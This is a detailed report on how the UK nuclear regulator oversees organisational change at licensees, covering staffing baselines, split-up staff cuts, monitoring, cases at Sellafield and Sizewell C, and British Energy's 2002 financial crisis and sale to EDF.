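Three of the six people leaving are on the eight-person emergency rota. Without a replacement, the rota would have five members, one below the minimum, so it needs an enabler.

In the second stage, procurement staff make the decisions while the engineers can still correct them, which is a form of shadow working. Between stages there is a hold point, at which managers check the evidence in the table. In its 2026 inspection guide, ONR tells inspectors to look for a willingness to delay the programme if a problem arises that the company has not planned for. A hold point is of little use if the company will not delay because it has already promised the savings to its shareholders.

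The licensee needs independent challenge before it approves the plan because, as HSE explains, enthusiasm for a plan, budget pressure and the stress of change can make it hard for managers to be objective. For a change of this significance, the Safety Directors Forum suggests an assessment by an independent, suitably qualified person, a review by a committee, and approval by a director or the committee's chair. The licensee's Nuclear Safety Committee, a senior advisory body, may also have to consider the proposal. ONR wants the people who run this process to have specific training and does not accept seniority as proof of competence.

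A good reviewer would object to the margin of six days. If one of the 18 people resigned, the department would be 176 days a year short until the company found a replacement, and the new engineer might take much longer to become fully useful. The reviewer could reasonably insist on a nineteenth post unless the manager could say which work would wait and why the delay would be safe.

Category 3 proposals get less scrutiny. They still need a reason, a risk assessment and an implementation plan, but their author or a local manager can usually approve them once somebody independent has checked the category. This is sensible because it leaves committees more time for larger changes, but it also gives managers a reason to make large changes look small.

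### Three small cuts

Suppose the company instead submits three separate proposals over 18 months, each to remove two posts. Each looks like a small cut to a team, which is one of ONR's examples for Category 3. ONR would get no advance notice of any of them and might learn about them only by reading the register. Splitting up a change in this way, known as salami slicing, can hide a shortage as well as avoid scrutiny.

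Before the first cut, the department can supply 168 more days of work than it needs. Removing two posts takes away 364 days, so the first proposal needs to save only 196 days of work. If the second and third proposals each remove two more posts but use the old baseline, they count the same 168 spare days again and also save only 196 days each. Together the three proposals save 588 days, leaving 18 people who can supply 3,276 days to do 3,612 days of work. Although each calculation seemed to balance, the department is 336 days short, which is nearly two people's work.

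The emergency rota can be depleted in the same way. If three proposals each remove a different member, each proposer counts eight names in the baseline and reports that seven will remain, but only five will remain once all three changes are made.

The company may not have meant to deceive anyone. Three managers could have proposed the cuts in good faith, or the company could have decided on each cut after the last failed to save enough. This is why ONR expects inspectors to look for linked changes in the register, and licensees to review the combined effect of all their changes. An up-to-date baseline would also help, because whoever wrote the second proposal would see that the spare days had gone.

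A licensee can make a change in stages without salami slicing if it assesses the whole change first. In the table of enablers, the company also releases two posts at a time, but under one Category 2 proposal that sets out the final organisation and counts the spare days once. ONR can see the full reduction in posts from the start, and the company can stop after the second stage if the contractor's work is poor.

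If a programme across several departments or power stations is too large for one proposal, ONR expects the licensee to write an overarching proposal that describes the whole programme, its combined risks, the order of the changes and who will oversee them. The licensee then makes the changes through separate implementation proposals, one for each part of the programme, each with its own category and detailed plan. Strategy papers may come before these proposals, but they do not receive a category.

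If a licensee were cutting engineering support at six stations, each station might plan to borrow a pipework specialist from a neighbour when its own was away. Each plan could look reasonable on its own, even if all six relied on the same two people. The overarching proposal should make this clear. ONR does not require the licensee to categorise the overarching proposal, but a licensee that leaves it uncategorised must show how it took the combined risk into account when categorising each part. If the licensee does categorise it, it must justify giving any part a lower category.

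Unrelated changes can also compete for the same experienced people. The Safety Directors Forum recommends considering other changes in every risk assessment, and notes that some licensees regularly give their Nuclear Safety Committee a summary of all their changes. A summary will not reveal every conflict, but it lets the committee see all the changes together.

### Watching what happens

The company has to decide in advance how it would know if the change was going wrong. For the engineering department, useful indicators would include overtime, modifications awaiting assessment, late pipework inspections, training completed, and resignations among staff the company wants to keep. A rise in accidents is a poor indicator because it comes too late, and serious nuclear accidents are far too rare to show the effect of a staff cut.

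ONR and HSE count overtime as a "leading" indicator, which gives warning before safety suffers, while the Safety Directors Forum lists it as a "lagging" one. The label matters little as long as somebody is responsible for acting on the figure. The company could agree, for instance, to pause the next release of posts if the backlog of modifications grew by a fifth.

HSE advises companies to start measuring before the change. If the department worked 220 hours of overtime a month afterwards, the company would need the earlier figures to tell whether that was up from 200 or from 50. Those figures might also show that the original 24 people were too few.

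The company must also plan what it will do if the indicators worsen. ONR wants changes to be reversible where possible and suggests that a licensee should keep the ability to reverse a change for a time where the consequences could be serious. The station might keep money for the deleted posts and arrange for some former staff to return temporarily. That would reduce the savings, so the company should include the cost when it compares its options.

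Some licensees carry out a post-implementation review, usually within six months of completing the change. The Safety Directors Forum suggests asking staff whether their workload has fallen, stayed much the same or increased, and whether their new roles are clear. HSE recommends looking for effects six months to a year afterwards. If the reactor's next maintenance shutdown were nine months away, it would be better to review the engineering department after a year, because a review at six months would miss the department's busiest period.

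The licensee formally closes the change when it has evidence that it has completed every action and updated the baseline. Some licensees also wait for the post-implementation review. If implementation starts long after approval, ONR expects the licensee to check that the proposal is still valid, since people it relied on may have retired.

The Safety Directors Forum acknowledges that licensees still carry out many assessments after a change has started or finished, because senior managers do not understand the process or their part in it. If a licensee assesses its engineering department after six people have left, it may find a problem but can no longer use those people to solve it. The Forum recommends counting these late assessments, which seems one of the simplest ways to tell whether the procedure influences decisions.

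### Other dangerous industries

The 2003 guidance sets out a similar process for companies outside the nuclear industry in three steps: getting organised, assessing the risks, and carrying out and monitoring the change. It gives the example of a 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, which killed five people. A recent reorganisation had left inexperienced team leaders arranging the cleaning of a vessel while reporting to an overworked manager. Mapping tasks and workloads is meant to reveal this kind of problem.

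The guidance is not compulsory, though HSE states that following it is enough to meet an employer's general legal duties. In *Organisational Change Management*, Tait and Whitehead (2017), safety engineers at the consultancy Atkins, compared the rules in several British industries. Offshore operators and the larger chemical sites had to revise their safety documents after significant organisational changes, but no regulation dealt specifically with how they managed those changes. Tait and Whitehead suggested that other industries could adopt something like the nuclear procedure. They warned that companies under financial pressure can come to see the procedure as an obstacle, which encourages box-ticking, shortcuts and salami slicing.

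General safety law still gave HSE some power to intervene. A former HSE inspector recalls on the Human Factors 101 web page *Organisational change* that HSE served improvement and prohibition notices over organisational changes in several cases. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, must have a procedure for every change that may affect safety, whether or not an inspector has noticed a problem.

Railways came closer to the nuclear approach. A European method, compulsory for mainline operators, required a risk assessment for any significant change, including an organisational one. To decide whether a change was significant, operators considered its worst credible consequence, how new and complex it was, whether they could monitor its effects and reverse it, and what other changes they had made recently. ONR's category definitions concentrate on consequences and leave reversibility for the later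 assessment. The railway criteria are better in this respect, because a change that a company cannot undo deserves more thought beforehand, even if it looks modest.

### How far the comparison with plant holds

No power station would be allowed to remove a quarter of its cooling pumps without first assessing the effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014) treats organisational changes, like engineering ones, as having potentially major implications for safety. This comparison gives good reasons to assess a change in advance, have somebody independent check it, and proceed in stages, but it does not hold in three respects.

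First, people react to the plan. Unlike a pump that engineers might replace, staff may start looking for other jobs as soon as they hear about a cut. Suppose the station announces its proposal in March and plans to release the first two people in September. By June, three engineers it wanted to keep have left, including the only one who understands the older pipework. The department now has 21 people, which could be mistaken for early progress towards 18. The company could have offered key people a reason to stay, or told staff sooner whose jobs were safe. Keeping the plan secret might delay the resignations, but then the company could not ask staff what their work involves.

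The Safety Directors Forum accepts in a footnote that approval in advance may be impossible when somebody leaves at short notice. The licensee can then only assess the gap afterwards and cover it as well as it can. This differs from a plant modification, which the licensee can usually choose when to begin.

Second, a company cannot restore expertise as easily as equipment. If a new pump performs badly, engineers may be able to put the old one back. If the station decides after a year that it needed all 24 people, it can quickly restore the six posts, but the people who held them may have retired or joined a competitor. New engineers can read the drawings, but they may take years to learn which ones are misleading. Enablers therefore matter more for changes to staffing than for changes to plant.

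Third, there are no failure-rate data for organisational structures. Engineers can test many identical pumps and use their failure rate to estimate the risk of an accident, but no company can test a hundred identical engineering departments with 24 people and a hundred with 18. The workload calculation shows whether the staff have enough days to do their work, but not how much more often a tired engineer will miss a crack or how much that increases the risk of an accident.

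This kind of uncertainty should be a reason to monitor organisational changes more closely. HSE gives it as a reason why companies often control them less thoroughly than plant changes, because their effects are less well understood and there are few generally accepted methods for assessing them. Human Factors 101 suggests asking senior managers what would happen if they managed a change badly, and then "how would you know this before a major incident occurs?" In the engineering department's case, the company might not know. It can improve its chances of finding out by measuring the backlog before the first person leaves and keeping the last two posts until the figures have held steady through a maintenance shutdown.

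## How has the regulator judged real reorganisations?

ONR publishes summaries of its inspections and longer reports on its licensing decisions. These suggest that ONR usually lets a reorganisation continue while pressing the licensee to correct the weaknesses, even if the licensee started too early. It was stricter with a company that did not yet have a licence.

### Starting too early at Sellafield

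Sellafield Ltd's *Transformation Plan* (2017) promised to reduce the site's risks faster and at less cost to the taxpayer as the reprocessing of spent fuel ended. It included a new system for how staff across the site organise and supervise their work. Sellafield agreed not to introduce the system site-wide without ONR's permission, and ONR set up inspections and assessments to help it decide. The agreement gave ONR more control than LC 36 does on its own.

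The agreement left Sellafield free to try the system out first. It chose to run trials at an old waste silo and at the plants that treat its most radioactive liquid waste. In August 2019 ONR sent a site inspector and a human factors specialist to the liquid waste plants, where they watched a start-of-shift meeting and talked to staff in the new roles. The trial had already begun, but Sellafield was still writing training material and assessing whether people were competent to supervise the work. ONR concluded that the trial "had started too early".

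The trial also left out two of the most important new roles, the supervisor of each task and the person who plans the work. It therefore exposed staff to the risks of an unfinished system and produced little of the evidence ONR would need to judge the site-wide change.

After an earlier inspection of the silo, ONR had asked Sellafield either to pause the trial there or to justify continuing it. It now made the same request for the waste plants. It gave an amber rating for LC 26, on the supervision of operations, and opened a formal issue at level 3, on a scale where 1 is the most serious and 4 is minor. The issue also covered breaches of the conditions on training, competence and management systems, and of general safety law. ONR did not cite LC 36, even though the cause was an organisational change.

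A request to pause or justify is weaker than a direction, because the company can argue its case instead of pausing. But ONR can make such a request quickly, and it puts the onus on the company to show that the trial is safe. According to ONR's *Six Monthly Site Report for Sellafield Site*, the trials were still going on between October 2019 and March 2020, and ONR was following up the issue it had raised. ONR was satisfied with Sellafield's approach to several other parts of the transformation, including its contracts with outside partners for major projects.

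ONR found a more basic failure in November 2023, during the inspection that revealed the spent fuel plants' shortage of reliability engineers. It examined one reorganisation by the plants' managers and another by the separate engineering department that supported the plants. The managers had completed theirs adequately, but the engineering department's compliance with the company's procedure was "rudimentary". A meeting about the department's reorganisation had gone ahead without enough members present, a key stakeholder had raised significant objections, and the department had made changes before anyone approved them.

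ONR judged that Sellafield fell short on both staffing and control of changes. It had already written to Sellafield about its shortage of engineers. In its summary, ONR said it would seek improvement but did not mention any order to reverse the change. Both groups were supposed to follow the same corporate arrangements, so the main weakness was probably in how the department's managers applied them. British Energy had a similar problem in the 1990s.

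### Refusing Sizewell C a licence, then recommending one

Sizewell C is a planned twin-reactor power station in Suffolk. The company behind it applied for a nuclear site licence in June 2020, when it needed to grow quickly. When ONR reported two years later, about 250 people were working on the project, and the company planned to have about 450 by the end of 2022. It was copying much of its management system from Hinkley Point C, whose arrangements for organisational change ONR had assessed in *NNB GenCo Licence Condition 36* (2012).

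ONR's *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) is mostly favourable. ONR found the company's structure, staffing and training suitable for that stage of the project, and its internal safety reviewers capable of influencing decisions. ONR still gave a red rating and recommended against a licence, because a shareholder agreement left control of key safety and security policies with the holding company. The holding company could therefore have overruled the applicant on matters for which the applicant would be legally responsible.

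The applicant had promised in March 2022 to correct this. That November, when the government invested in the project, a new shareholder agreement gave the applicant control of the policies. ONR reviewed the agreement and was satisfied by February 2023. It then reassessed the parts of the organisation that had changed, and its *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) recommended granting the licence.

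In December 2023 the company had the equivalent of 655 full-time staff, against a plan of 717. Its nuclear baseline contained 323 posts. ONR accepted the gaps because the company had plans to recruit for every baseline vacancy and manage the risks in the meantime. It was less satisfied with the quality department, where a staff shortage had delayed work on the management system and its audits. ONR opened two formal issues and closed them once it saw enough progress.

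The company was also late in transferring key staff to its own employment. It had told ONR in 2022 that it would do this, but discussions with shareholders and possible investors delayed it. The first two transfers, of its managing directors, took place in January 2024, and it aimed to move the rest of its core safety capability by April 2025. Until then it relied mainly on staff seconded from EDF Energy under a contract that prevented EDF from cancelling a secondment. ONR thought this gave the company about as much control as employing them would. That seems fair, since secondees usually had to give three to six months' notice to leave, and ordinary employees can resign too.

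A harder problem was the company's use of EDF Nuclear Services, a pool of technical staff that also works for Hinkley Point C and EDF's existing power stations. Several licensees might need the same specialist at the same time. The pool was filling 67 of Sizewell C's baseline posts with the equivalent of 21 full-time staff, or more than three posts per full-time equivalent.

EDF planned to turn the pool into a separate organisation owned jointly by the licensees it served. ONR's *EDF Energy Nuclear Generation Limited* (2024) describes how inspectors examined the pool in November 2023, before the change. According to the ONR reassessment, they found no significant shortfalls in how the licensees oversaw the pool at the time, but the arrangements were not yet robust enough for the next phase. ONR could tell EDF this before the new organisation was created, whereas at Sellafield it had found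 the problems only after the changes had begun.

### Cutting staff

In 2021 Sellafield agreed, under a government spending settlement, to cut its workforce from 11,600 to 9,100 by 2031. This cut of more than a fifth was the largest recently proposed at a licensee. Dunton (2024) writes in *NAO*, a Civil Service World article on a National Audit Office report, that Sellafield's own safety assurance team warned in 2022 that the site was "becoming increasingly unsafe", partly because it had too few suitably trained people. Buildings often had to shut because there were not enough staff to run them safely, which had been very rare before the pandemic.

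In October 2023 Sellafield's board abandoned the target and raised the authorised headcount from 11,200 to 12,000. It did not discuss this with the Treasury. Sellafield had never produced a workforce plan that showed how it could lose 2,500 people without harming the site.

A licensee could commit itself to such a cut without first showing that it was safe, probably because a spending target is not yet a proposal to remove particular posts. It is more like a strategy paper, which the licensee does not have to categorise. The change procedure would have applied to each round of cuts, but by then managers would already have been working to a fixed budget.

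ONR's 2026 inspection guide lists "misaligned headcount reductions" among the signs that a licensee may be short of money. If the licensee cannot justify the reductions, inspectors should escalate the matter, even when another body controls the budget, such as the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body that owns Sellafield. ONR also examined the NDA's own reorganisation, "One NDA", and found an overall lack of clarity about its scope, risks and how the NDA would monitor it. The NDA's subsidiaries hold the site licences, so LC 36 binds them and not the NDA.

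Too few staff can also prolong a hazard without causing an accident. If Sellafield shuts a waste plant because the shift is below its minimum, it avoids running the plant unsafely, but the waste stays where it is. According to the National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), one old silo has leaked about 2,100 litres of contaminated water a day since 2019, and the leak may continue until Sellafield empties that part of the silo in the late 2040s or early 2050s. Sellafield and its regulators consider the present risk low. Sellafield hopes to speed up waste removal partly by pausing less often for lack of staff, mainly through less sickness absence and better delivery of mandatory training.

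EDF planned a smaller cut at Hunterston B, a closed power station in Scotland, in a more sensible order. It would reduce the operations department only after the first reactor was free of fuel. Some routine work would then stop, and the emergency scheme would no longer need two reactor desk engineers. In 2023 ONR inspected how EDF had applied its change procedure to these plans. An inspector can check whether a reactor still contains fuel, so defuelling is a better trigger for a staff cut than a date in a spending plan.

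EDF was preparing to close other stations, and ONR's *LC36 Central Support Function* (2021) describes an inspection of the head-office teams that supported them. One of those stations, Dungeness B in Kent, later received a green rating for LC 36. ONR's *Dungeness B* (2026) calls the station's change process "robust" and says a new resource strategy and people plan had significantly improved how it managed staffing risks. ONR still opened a minor issue about a weakness the station had found itself.

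### Has ONR ever ordered a halt?

None of these accounts mentions a direction to halt a change under paragraph 6 of LC 36, and it is unclear whether ONR or its predecessor has ever given one. In its best-known intervention, the regulator used an audit report to tell British Energy to stop its job cuts, and the company accepted the report's main findings.

In its 2024 guide to organisational change, ONR says "it is envisaged that this power will be used rarely". That is tentative wording for a power that was then 25 years old, and it would be consistent with ONR never having used it. According to the guide, after a direction ONR and the licensee should discuss the change and try to agree a way forward. ONR would then give formal consent for the change, amended if necessary, to continue.

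ONR could stop a cut without issuing a direction, so a lack of directions would not show that it has never stopped one. Suppose a licensee plans to remove ten safety engineers and mentions this to its inspector before starting the redundancy consultation, as ONR expects. The inspector doubts that the remaining engineers could handle the work, and the company decides to remove only four. Its formal proposal would contain only the smaller cut, and the public might never learn of the larger one. The published record would look the same if the company had only ever wanted to remove four engineers and the inspector had raised no objection.

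The share of amber inspection ratings is a poor estimate of how many reorganisations go wrong. ONR chooses which departments to visit and which changes to sample, often because it already has concerns. It would be more useful to know how many proposals licensees withdrew, reduced or delayed after talking to ONR, and how long ONR took to decide.

### Too slow or too lenient?

The government's taskforce argued in 2025 that British nuclear regulation demands too much work for too little safety, and criticised the length and complexity of safety cases. According to 39 Essex Chambers, the government has accepted the taskforce's proposals. The criticism of safety cases does not prove that ONR is slow to deal with reorganisations, but a licensee could easily make a proposal to merge two departments too long and complex as well.

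In response, ONR has promised shorter guidance on safety cases. For organisational change, it already accepts a simplified procedure at low-hazard sites, provided the licensee still assesses the risks. It also says a new company will not necessarily be "right first time" and that the company's procedure should not hold back its growth. ONR expects few proposals to fall into the top category.

Sizewell C is weak evidence of delay. ONR recommended the licence 14 months after it was satisfied with the new shareholder agreement, but the applicant had also lacked the land rights it needed, and much of its organisation had changed since the first assessment.

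The best evidence of disproportionate work comes from a July 2025 inspection of Sellafield's emergency arrangements. ONR found that the site's system for setting minimum staffing levels placed a "disproportionate administrative and bureaucratic burden" on the company. Some plants still based their minimum on hazards that had shrunk, probably because amending the safety case was so laborious. Many plants also specified particular post-holders instead of the tasks to be done. If one of those people was absent, the plant might restrict its operations even though a colleague could have done the job.

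Sellafield had identified many of these problems itself. ONR gave an amber rating for LC 11 (emergency arrangements) and recommended simplifying the system. ONR found no increased risk to workers or the public. Some of the shutdowns that Sellafield blamed on staff shortages may therefore have been unnecessary, although this would not explain why the spent fuel plants were so short of reliability engineers.

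Despite all this paperwork, the inspector knew of no robust arrangement for routinely checking how absences at several plants would together affect the site's emergency response. This was a serious omission because an earthquake could affect many plants at once. The company was spending too much effort on individual absences and too little on their combined effect, and could probably reduce the burden and improve safety at the same time.

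Others make the opposite complaint, that the regulator seldom stops cuts, and Sellafield is the best example for this side too. Its managers began a trial before they had shown that the supervisors were competent, and the trials were still running months after ONR objected. Its engineering department reorganised without approval and received an amber rating. For two years the company also kept a target of 2,500 fewer staff, until its own board dropped it.

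In ONR's defence, halting a reorganisation has its own risks. If half a department has already moved to a new structure, stopping there might leave two people who each think the other is responsible for an alarm. ONR's discussions with Sellafield may also have influenced the board. But the risk of halting is a weaker defence for a change that has barely begun, such as the 2019 trials, where going back to the old system for a few months would probably have been safe. ONR let Sellafield argue for continuing, when it could have made the company finish training its supervisors first.

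## What happened when British Energy ran out of money and was then sold?

ONR can press a licensee to hire engineers or repair its plant, but the licensee needs the money to do so. In September 2002, less than three years after the NII had told it to stop cutting staff, British Energy asked the government for an emergency loan.

### From special dividend to emergency loan

British Energy sold its electricity at market prices, while its largest costs were fixed. According to the National Audit Office's *Risk Management* (2004), the company paid BNFL about £400 million a year to supply its fuel and deal with it after use. These payments made up 34% of its costs in 2001/02 and rose with inflation even when electricity prices fell. Running the reactors less would have saved little, because most of a nuclear station's costs stay the same when it is idle.

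The Department of Trade and Industry, then responsible for energy, expected greater competition to lower wholesale prices by at least 10–15%. British Energy could have coped with a fall of that size, but prices eventually fell by about 40%. The company warned the department that it could lose up to £50 million in 2001/02 if prices stayed at £20 per megawatt-hour, and £200 million if they fell to £17.50. On those figures, each £1 fall in the price would cost it about £60 million a year.

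British Energy's rivals had protected themselves from falling wholesale prices by buying companies that sold electricity to households, whose bills fell much less. British Energy bought one in Wales with 1.3 million customers in 1999, but thought it needed at least four million and sold the business the next year. It also paid £650 million for a coal-fired power station and wrote its value down to £300 million in 2002. Taylor (2008), in *Nuclear Power and Deregulated Electricity Markets*, considers the strategy sensible but badly executed.

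Meanwhile the company was paying dividends to its shareholders, including a special dividend of £432 million in 1999, about a tenth of its stock market value. When it halved its ordinary dividend in 2000, the share price fell 15% in a day. Fearing another fall, it announced a full dividend in May 2002 and was still making payments that July. By then it was asking the government and BNFL for help, and both took the dividend as a sign that its position was not as bad as it claimed.

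That summer the company tried and failed to borrow money in the United States, and in August a vibrating machine forced the Torness power station to shut. At the end of the month the company had £78 million in cash, probably too little for September's bills, according to the National Audit Office's *The restructuring of British Energy* (2006). It could have drawn another £610 million from its banks, but the directors thought it might be unlawful to borrow money they could not be sure of repaying. After talks with BNFL failed, they announced on 5 September that they were seeking government support. Four days later the government offered a loan of up to £410 million, and on 26 September it raised the limit to £650 million. When it asked for help, the company was £280 million short, well below the amount of its 1999 special dividend.

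The permanent rescue took until January 2005. The main lenders exchanged their claims for new bonds and 97.5% of the shares, leaving the old shareholders with 2.5%. The government took on or guaranteed most of the cost of dealing with used fuel and dismantling the stations. In return, the company agreed to contribute 65% of its spare cash each year. It had already repaid the emergency loan.

### Planning for an insolvent licensee

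Before the company asked for help, the NII had told the department that it was worried about regulating British Energy in administration, a legal process in which an outsider runs an insolvent company for its creditors. An administrator can often save money by closing a factory, but some of British Energy's reactors would have had to stay fuelled for many years after closing, with staff to cool them, because there was not enough capacity to take all of the company's used fuel.

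The company would have remained the licensee until it was formally dissolved, but the administrator would have had a duty to the creditors and no overriding duty to safety. The NII could have ordered a repair and found there was no money for it. It also feared that uncertainty would damage morale and drive skilled people away. If nobody bought the stations, a liquidator could have disclaimed them and they would have passed to the Crown, but the engineers would have been free to leave.

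The National Audit Office reports that the department began contingency planning in April 2002, and that this involved the NII and covered nuclear safety. On 26 November 2002 a minister told MPs that nuclear site licences contained no provisions on insolvency and that HSE had no formal contingency arrangements for it (Hansard, 2002). These accounts can both be true, because the department was planning for one failing company and the MP had asked about arrangements for any site. The minister added that HSE was considering how to increase its surveillance of sites in this position, which was rather late, since British Energy had asked for help almost twelve weeks earlier.

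The department's advisers estimated that a rescue would cost taxpayers £1.4–2.5 billion and administration £1.2–2.5 billion. Because the estimates were so close, the department based its decision on the other risks. These included the NII's concern about losing staff, so the danger to the company's expertise was part of the case for a rescue, although nobody could know how many people would have left. In July 2007 the Public Accounts Committee's *Forty-Third Report* noted that the government was still considering a special form of administration for such companies and had no timetable for deciding.

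### Did the crisis affect the power stations?

The most consistent evidence is the load factor, the electricity the stations produced as a percentage of what they would have produced at full capacity all year. The practical maximum was 88–90%. The National Audit Office gives these figures:

| Year to 31 March | Load factor | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 74% | NII publishes its audit of the job cuts |
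| 2001 | 75% | Company first warns the government about its finances |
| 2002 | 81% | Government's advisers begin examining its accounts |
| 2003 | 76% | Torness shutdown and emergency loan |
| 2004 | 77% | Company starts a programme to improve reliability |
| 2005 | 71% | Rescue completed |

Taylor says under-investment made the stations less reliable and contributed to the collapse. The load factors only partly support this, because the best year of the six ended five months before the company asked for help. Load factors are also a poor measure of safety, since operators who shut a reactor at the first sign of trouble lose output.

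In May 2002 a gas circulator at Torness, one of the machines that drive coolant gas through the reactor, suddenly broke up, apparently because of an unexpected fatigue crack. In August a circulator on the other reactor began to vibrate, and the operators shut it down before it could do further damage. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's Third National Report* (2004), the NII then required a revised safety case, and the company inspected every circulator impeller in service at the station. HSE did not blame a shortage of money. The lost income helped to cause the company's financial crisis, but there is no evidence that financial problems damaged the plant.

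The failure at Heysham 1 in October 2003 looks more like the result of delayed investment. A cast-iron cooling pipe broke and flooded part of the turbine hall basement, and some water reached the reactor basement. The company already knew that seawater had corroded the pipework, and it was replacing the pipes in phases. A richer company might have finished sooner, but that is a guess.

The evidence of poor maintenance planning is better. In November 2003 Mike Alexander, the chief executive, said that poor co-ordination between teams was causing maintenance programmes to slip. "Our planning is poor and our work takes longer to do," he said, according to The Electricity Forum's *British Energy to crack down on inefficiencies*. The company later planned to spend an extra £70–120 million a year on improving reliability, including training and project management as well as equipment, which suggests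 it thought its earlier spending had been too low.

A later chief executive, Bill Coley, blamed the stations' problems on "previous under-investment", according to The Independent's *Shake-up at British Energy ousts nuclear chief*. At one point the previous month, Sizewell B had been the only station operating. Coley had an interest in blaming an earlier period, and some of the trouble came from boiler cracks at stations opened in 1976. World Nuclear News' *British Energy's PWR performance* reports that Sizewell B, the newest station, once ran for 516 days between refuelling shutdowns without an unplanned stop. The same company owned all the stations, so age and design must explain part of the difference in reliability.

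British Energy probably lost some output because it invested too little. It is much less clear whether the crisis also led to a loss of expertise. The NII feared that staff would leave if the company went into administration, but the company never did, so this fear is not evidence that anyone left. During the crisis, the company was strengthening its training staff at the stations and introducing a common system for managing maintenance.

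The government's loan may also have protected safety. In 2003, after reducing the loan limit, the government raised it again because some plants had temporarily closed. A company without such credit would have found it harder to keep a reactor shut while engineers investigated a fault.

### The sale to EDF

EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, bought British Energy in January 2009. A decade earlier, EDF had outbid British Energy for two English electricity suppliers. The purchase therefore brought the nuclear stations into a group with household customers, which British Energy had lacked in 2002.

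The sale changed the owner, but the licensee remained the same legal company and did not need new licences. Under ONR's current guidance, the sale would still be a Category 1 organisational change. ONR warns that a sale can remove nuclear expertise from the board, leaving directors who do not understand why a reactor needs several layers of protection. It also warns that the two companies' standards may not match, or that managers may be unsure who is responsible for what. The guidance dates from 2024, so the NII may have put its questions to EDF differently.

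EDF already ran a large fleet of pressurised water reactors in France, but only one of British Energy's 15 reactors, Sizewell B, was of that type. The other 14 were advanced gas-cooled reactors, a design unique to Britain. A director with thirty years' experience in France might know little about their graphite cores. The licensee's board therefore needed people who understood the British design and could refuse an instruction from EDF in Paris that did not suit it.

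The licensee's independence would also matter if EDF wanted the same specialists for its French stations. A British owner with several businesses could create the same problem, so the owner's nationality matters less than whether the licensee can keep the people it needs and shut down a reactor without the owner's permission.

Before the 1999 audit, British Energy had proposed merging the two licensees, but the merger took much longer than it had hoped. HSE still listed separate English and Scottish companies in September 2004. A single licensee, now called EDF Energy Nuclear Generation Limited, eventually replaced them. It needed its own licence for any station it took over from the other company.

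If a company asked to relicense a site today, ONR would seek the government's assurance about the company's finances. The sale of a parent company would not automatically trigger this check, though ONR can seek the same assurance at other times and expects to do so rarely. The check seems more necessary for a sale than for a relicensing that merges two subsidiaries of the same group, because a new owner can change the money available for safety far more than such a merger can.

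### Would today's rules have helped in 2002?

In its 2004 report, the Health and Safety Executive assured other governments that it used LC 36 to ensure that licensees maintained adequate resources. This overstated the condition, which did not yet require licensees to have enough money and people. It now does, and ONR expects licensees to have worked out how much money safety requires and to have either that money or arrangements for getting it.

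Inspectors still rely on warning signs such as unfilled posts and late maintenance, not on routine checks of the accounts. If an inspector cannot resolve such a problem and suspects a shortage of money, they refer it to a more senior inspector and to ONR's head of profession for the subject, who would normally talk to the licensee first. ONR can then review the licensee's accounts, investment plans and nuclear baseline. If it suspects a breach, it can hire outside financial experts before deciding how to enforce the condition.

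Some of these signs appeared at British Energy long before 2002. In 1999 the auditors found teams that were too small, and some promised improvements to plant were already late. In January 2002 pipes in the fire-spray system at Dungeness B leaked, and the company shut both reactors. The NII directed it to reassess the system's safety. The leaks might have made an inspector wonder whether the company was spending enough on the plant, but pipes can also leak at well-funded companies.

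The signs would have been a poor guide to when British Energy would run out of money. In 1999 the company could afford more engineers but chose to pay a special dividend. ONR's guidance covers whether a licensee is willing to spend as well as whether it is able to, so the present duty would have been most useful in that year. The NII could have asked the company to show that it had set aside enough money for safety before it paid £432 million to its shareholders. British Energy might still have satisfied the NII, since few people expected prices to fall so far.

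By 2002 the clearest warnings were in electricity prices and the company's accounts. The government's advisers saw the accounts early that year and predicted in April that the company would have serious difficulty refinancing within six to nine months. The company asked for help five months later. An inspector who began with a late repair, ruled out technical causes and then referred the matter upwards would probably have reached the same conclusion later than the advisers.

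No licence condition could have provided the money British Energy lacked. ONR could prosecute a licensee for having too little money, but a fine would further reduce its funds. Ordering a reactor to shut might be necessary for safety, but it would stop the reactor's income while most of its costs continued. If a parent company controls the licensee's budget, ONR expects the parent to co-operate and may ask to see the agreement between them. EDF's greater wealth made another collapse less likely, but the licence did not oblige EDF to pay for one if it happened.

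Money is more secure if a company has to set it aside in advance. British Energy's decommissioning fund held £411 million in March 2002, but that money was for dismantling the stations. The rescue agreements also required the company to build up a cash reserve, initially £490 million, before it paid any dividend. It had to keep the reserve until it regained a good credit rating or could raise equivalent funds. A similar rule in 1999 might have stopped the special dividend. The reserve requirement came from a contract with the government, whereas LC 36 requires "adequate" resources and does not specify a reserve.

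## How is gradual loss of staff and knowledge detected?

A well-funded licensee can still lose expertise it needs without anyone deciding that it should. The change procedure starts when somebody proposes a change, so a retirement or a long illness does not trigger it. Nor does it start when skills fade from lack of practice, for example when an employee last did a certain calculation six years ago and would now struggle with it.

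The procedure also has sensible exemptions. ONR does not expect licensees to use it when one qualified employee simply replaces another, and the Safety Directors Forum would exempt short vacancies if managers have arranged cover and are monitoring it. Without these exemptions, a large site would have to assess hundreds of routine departures a year. But over time, exempt departures can together do as much harm as a redundancy programme.

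Capability can fall even if nobody leaves. If the pipes at an old plant begin to need twice as many inspections, a team that was large enough last year is now too small, but the licensee has made no organisational change that it could assess. In its 2026 inspection guide, ONR tells inspectors to ask people at every level, from the board to the workforce, about signs of a gradual decline in nuclear safety.

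### More people, but not always the right ones

Britain's nuclear workforce is growing. The *Nuclear Workforce Assessment* (2025), by the science skills charity Cogent Skills, counted 96,000 civil and defence workers in April 2024, up from 83,000 in the previous assessment. About 5,000 of the increase came from sites that had not reported before. Early results from the next assessment put the total at over 100,000 in 2025 (Langford, 2026, *Nuclear workforce passes a hundred thousand across sectors*).

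The workforce grew even though 6,094 people left in the year to April 2024. Cogent Skills gives this as 8% of the workforce, but it is about 6% of 96,000. The 8% figure probably leaves out part of the supply chain, whose size is an estimate. Among workers aged 60 and over, 20% left, compared with 5–9% in most other age groups. But more than three-quarters of the leavers were under 60, so a licensee that prepares only for retirements will be unprepared for most of its losses.

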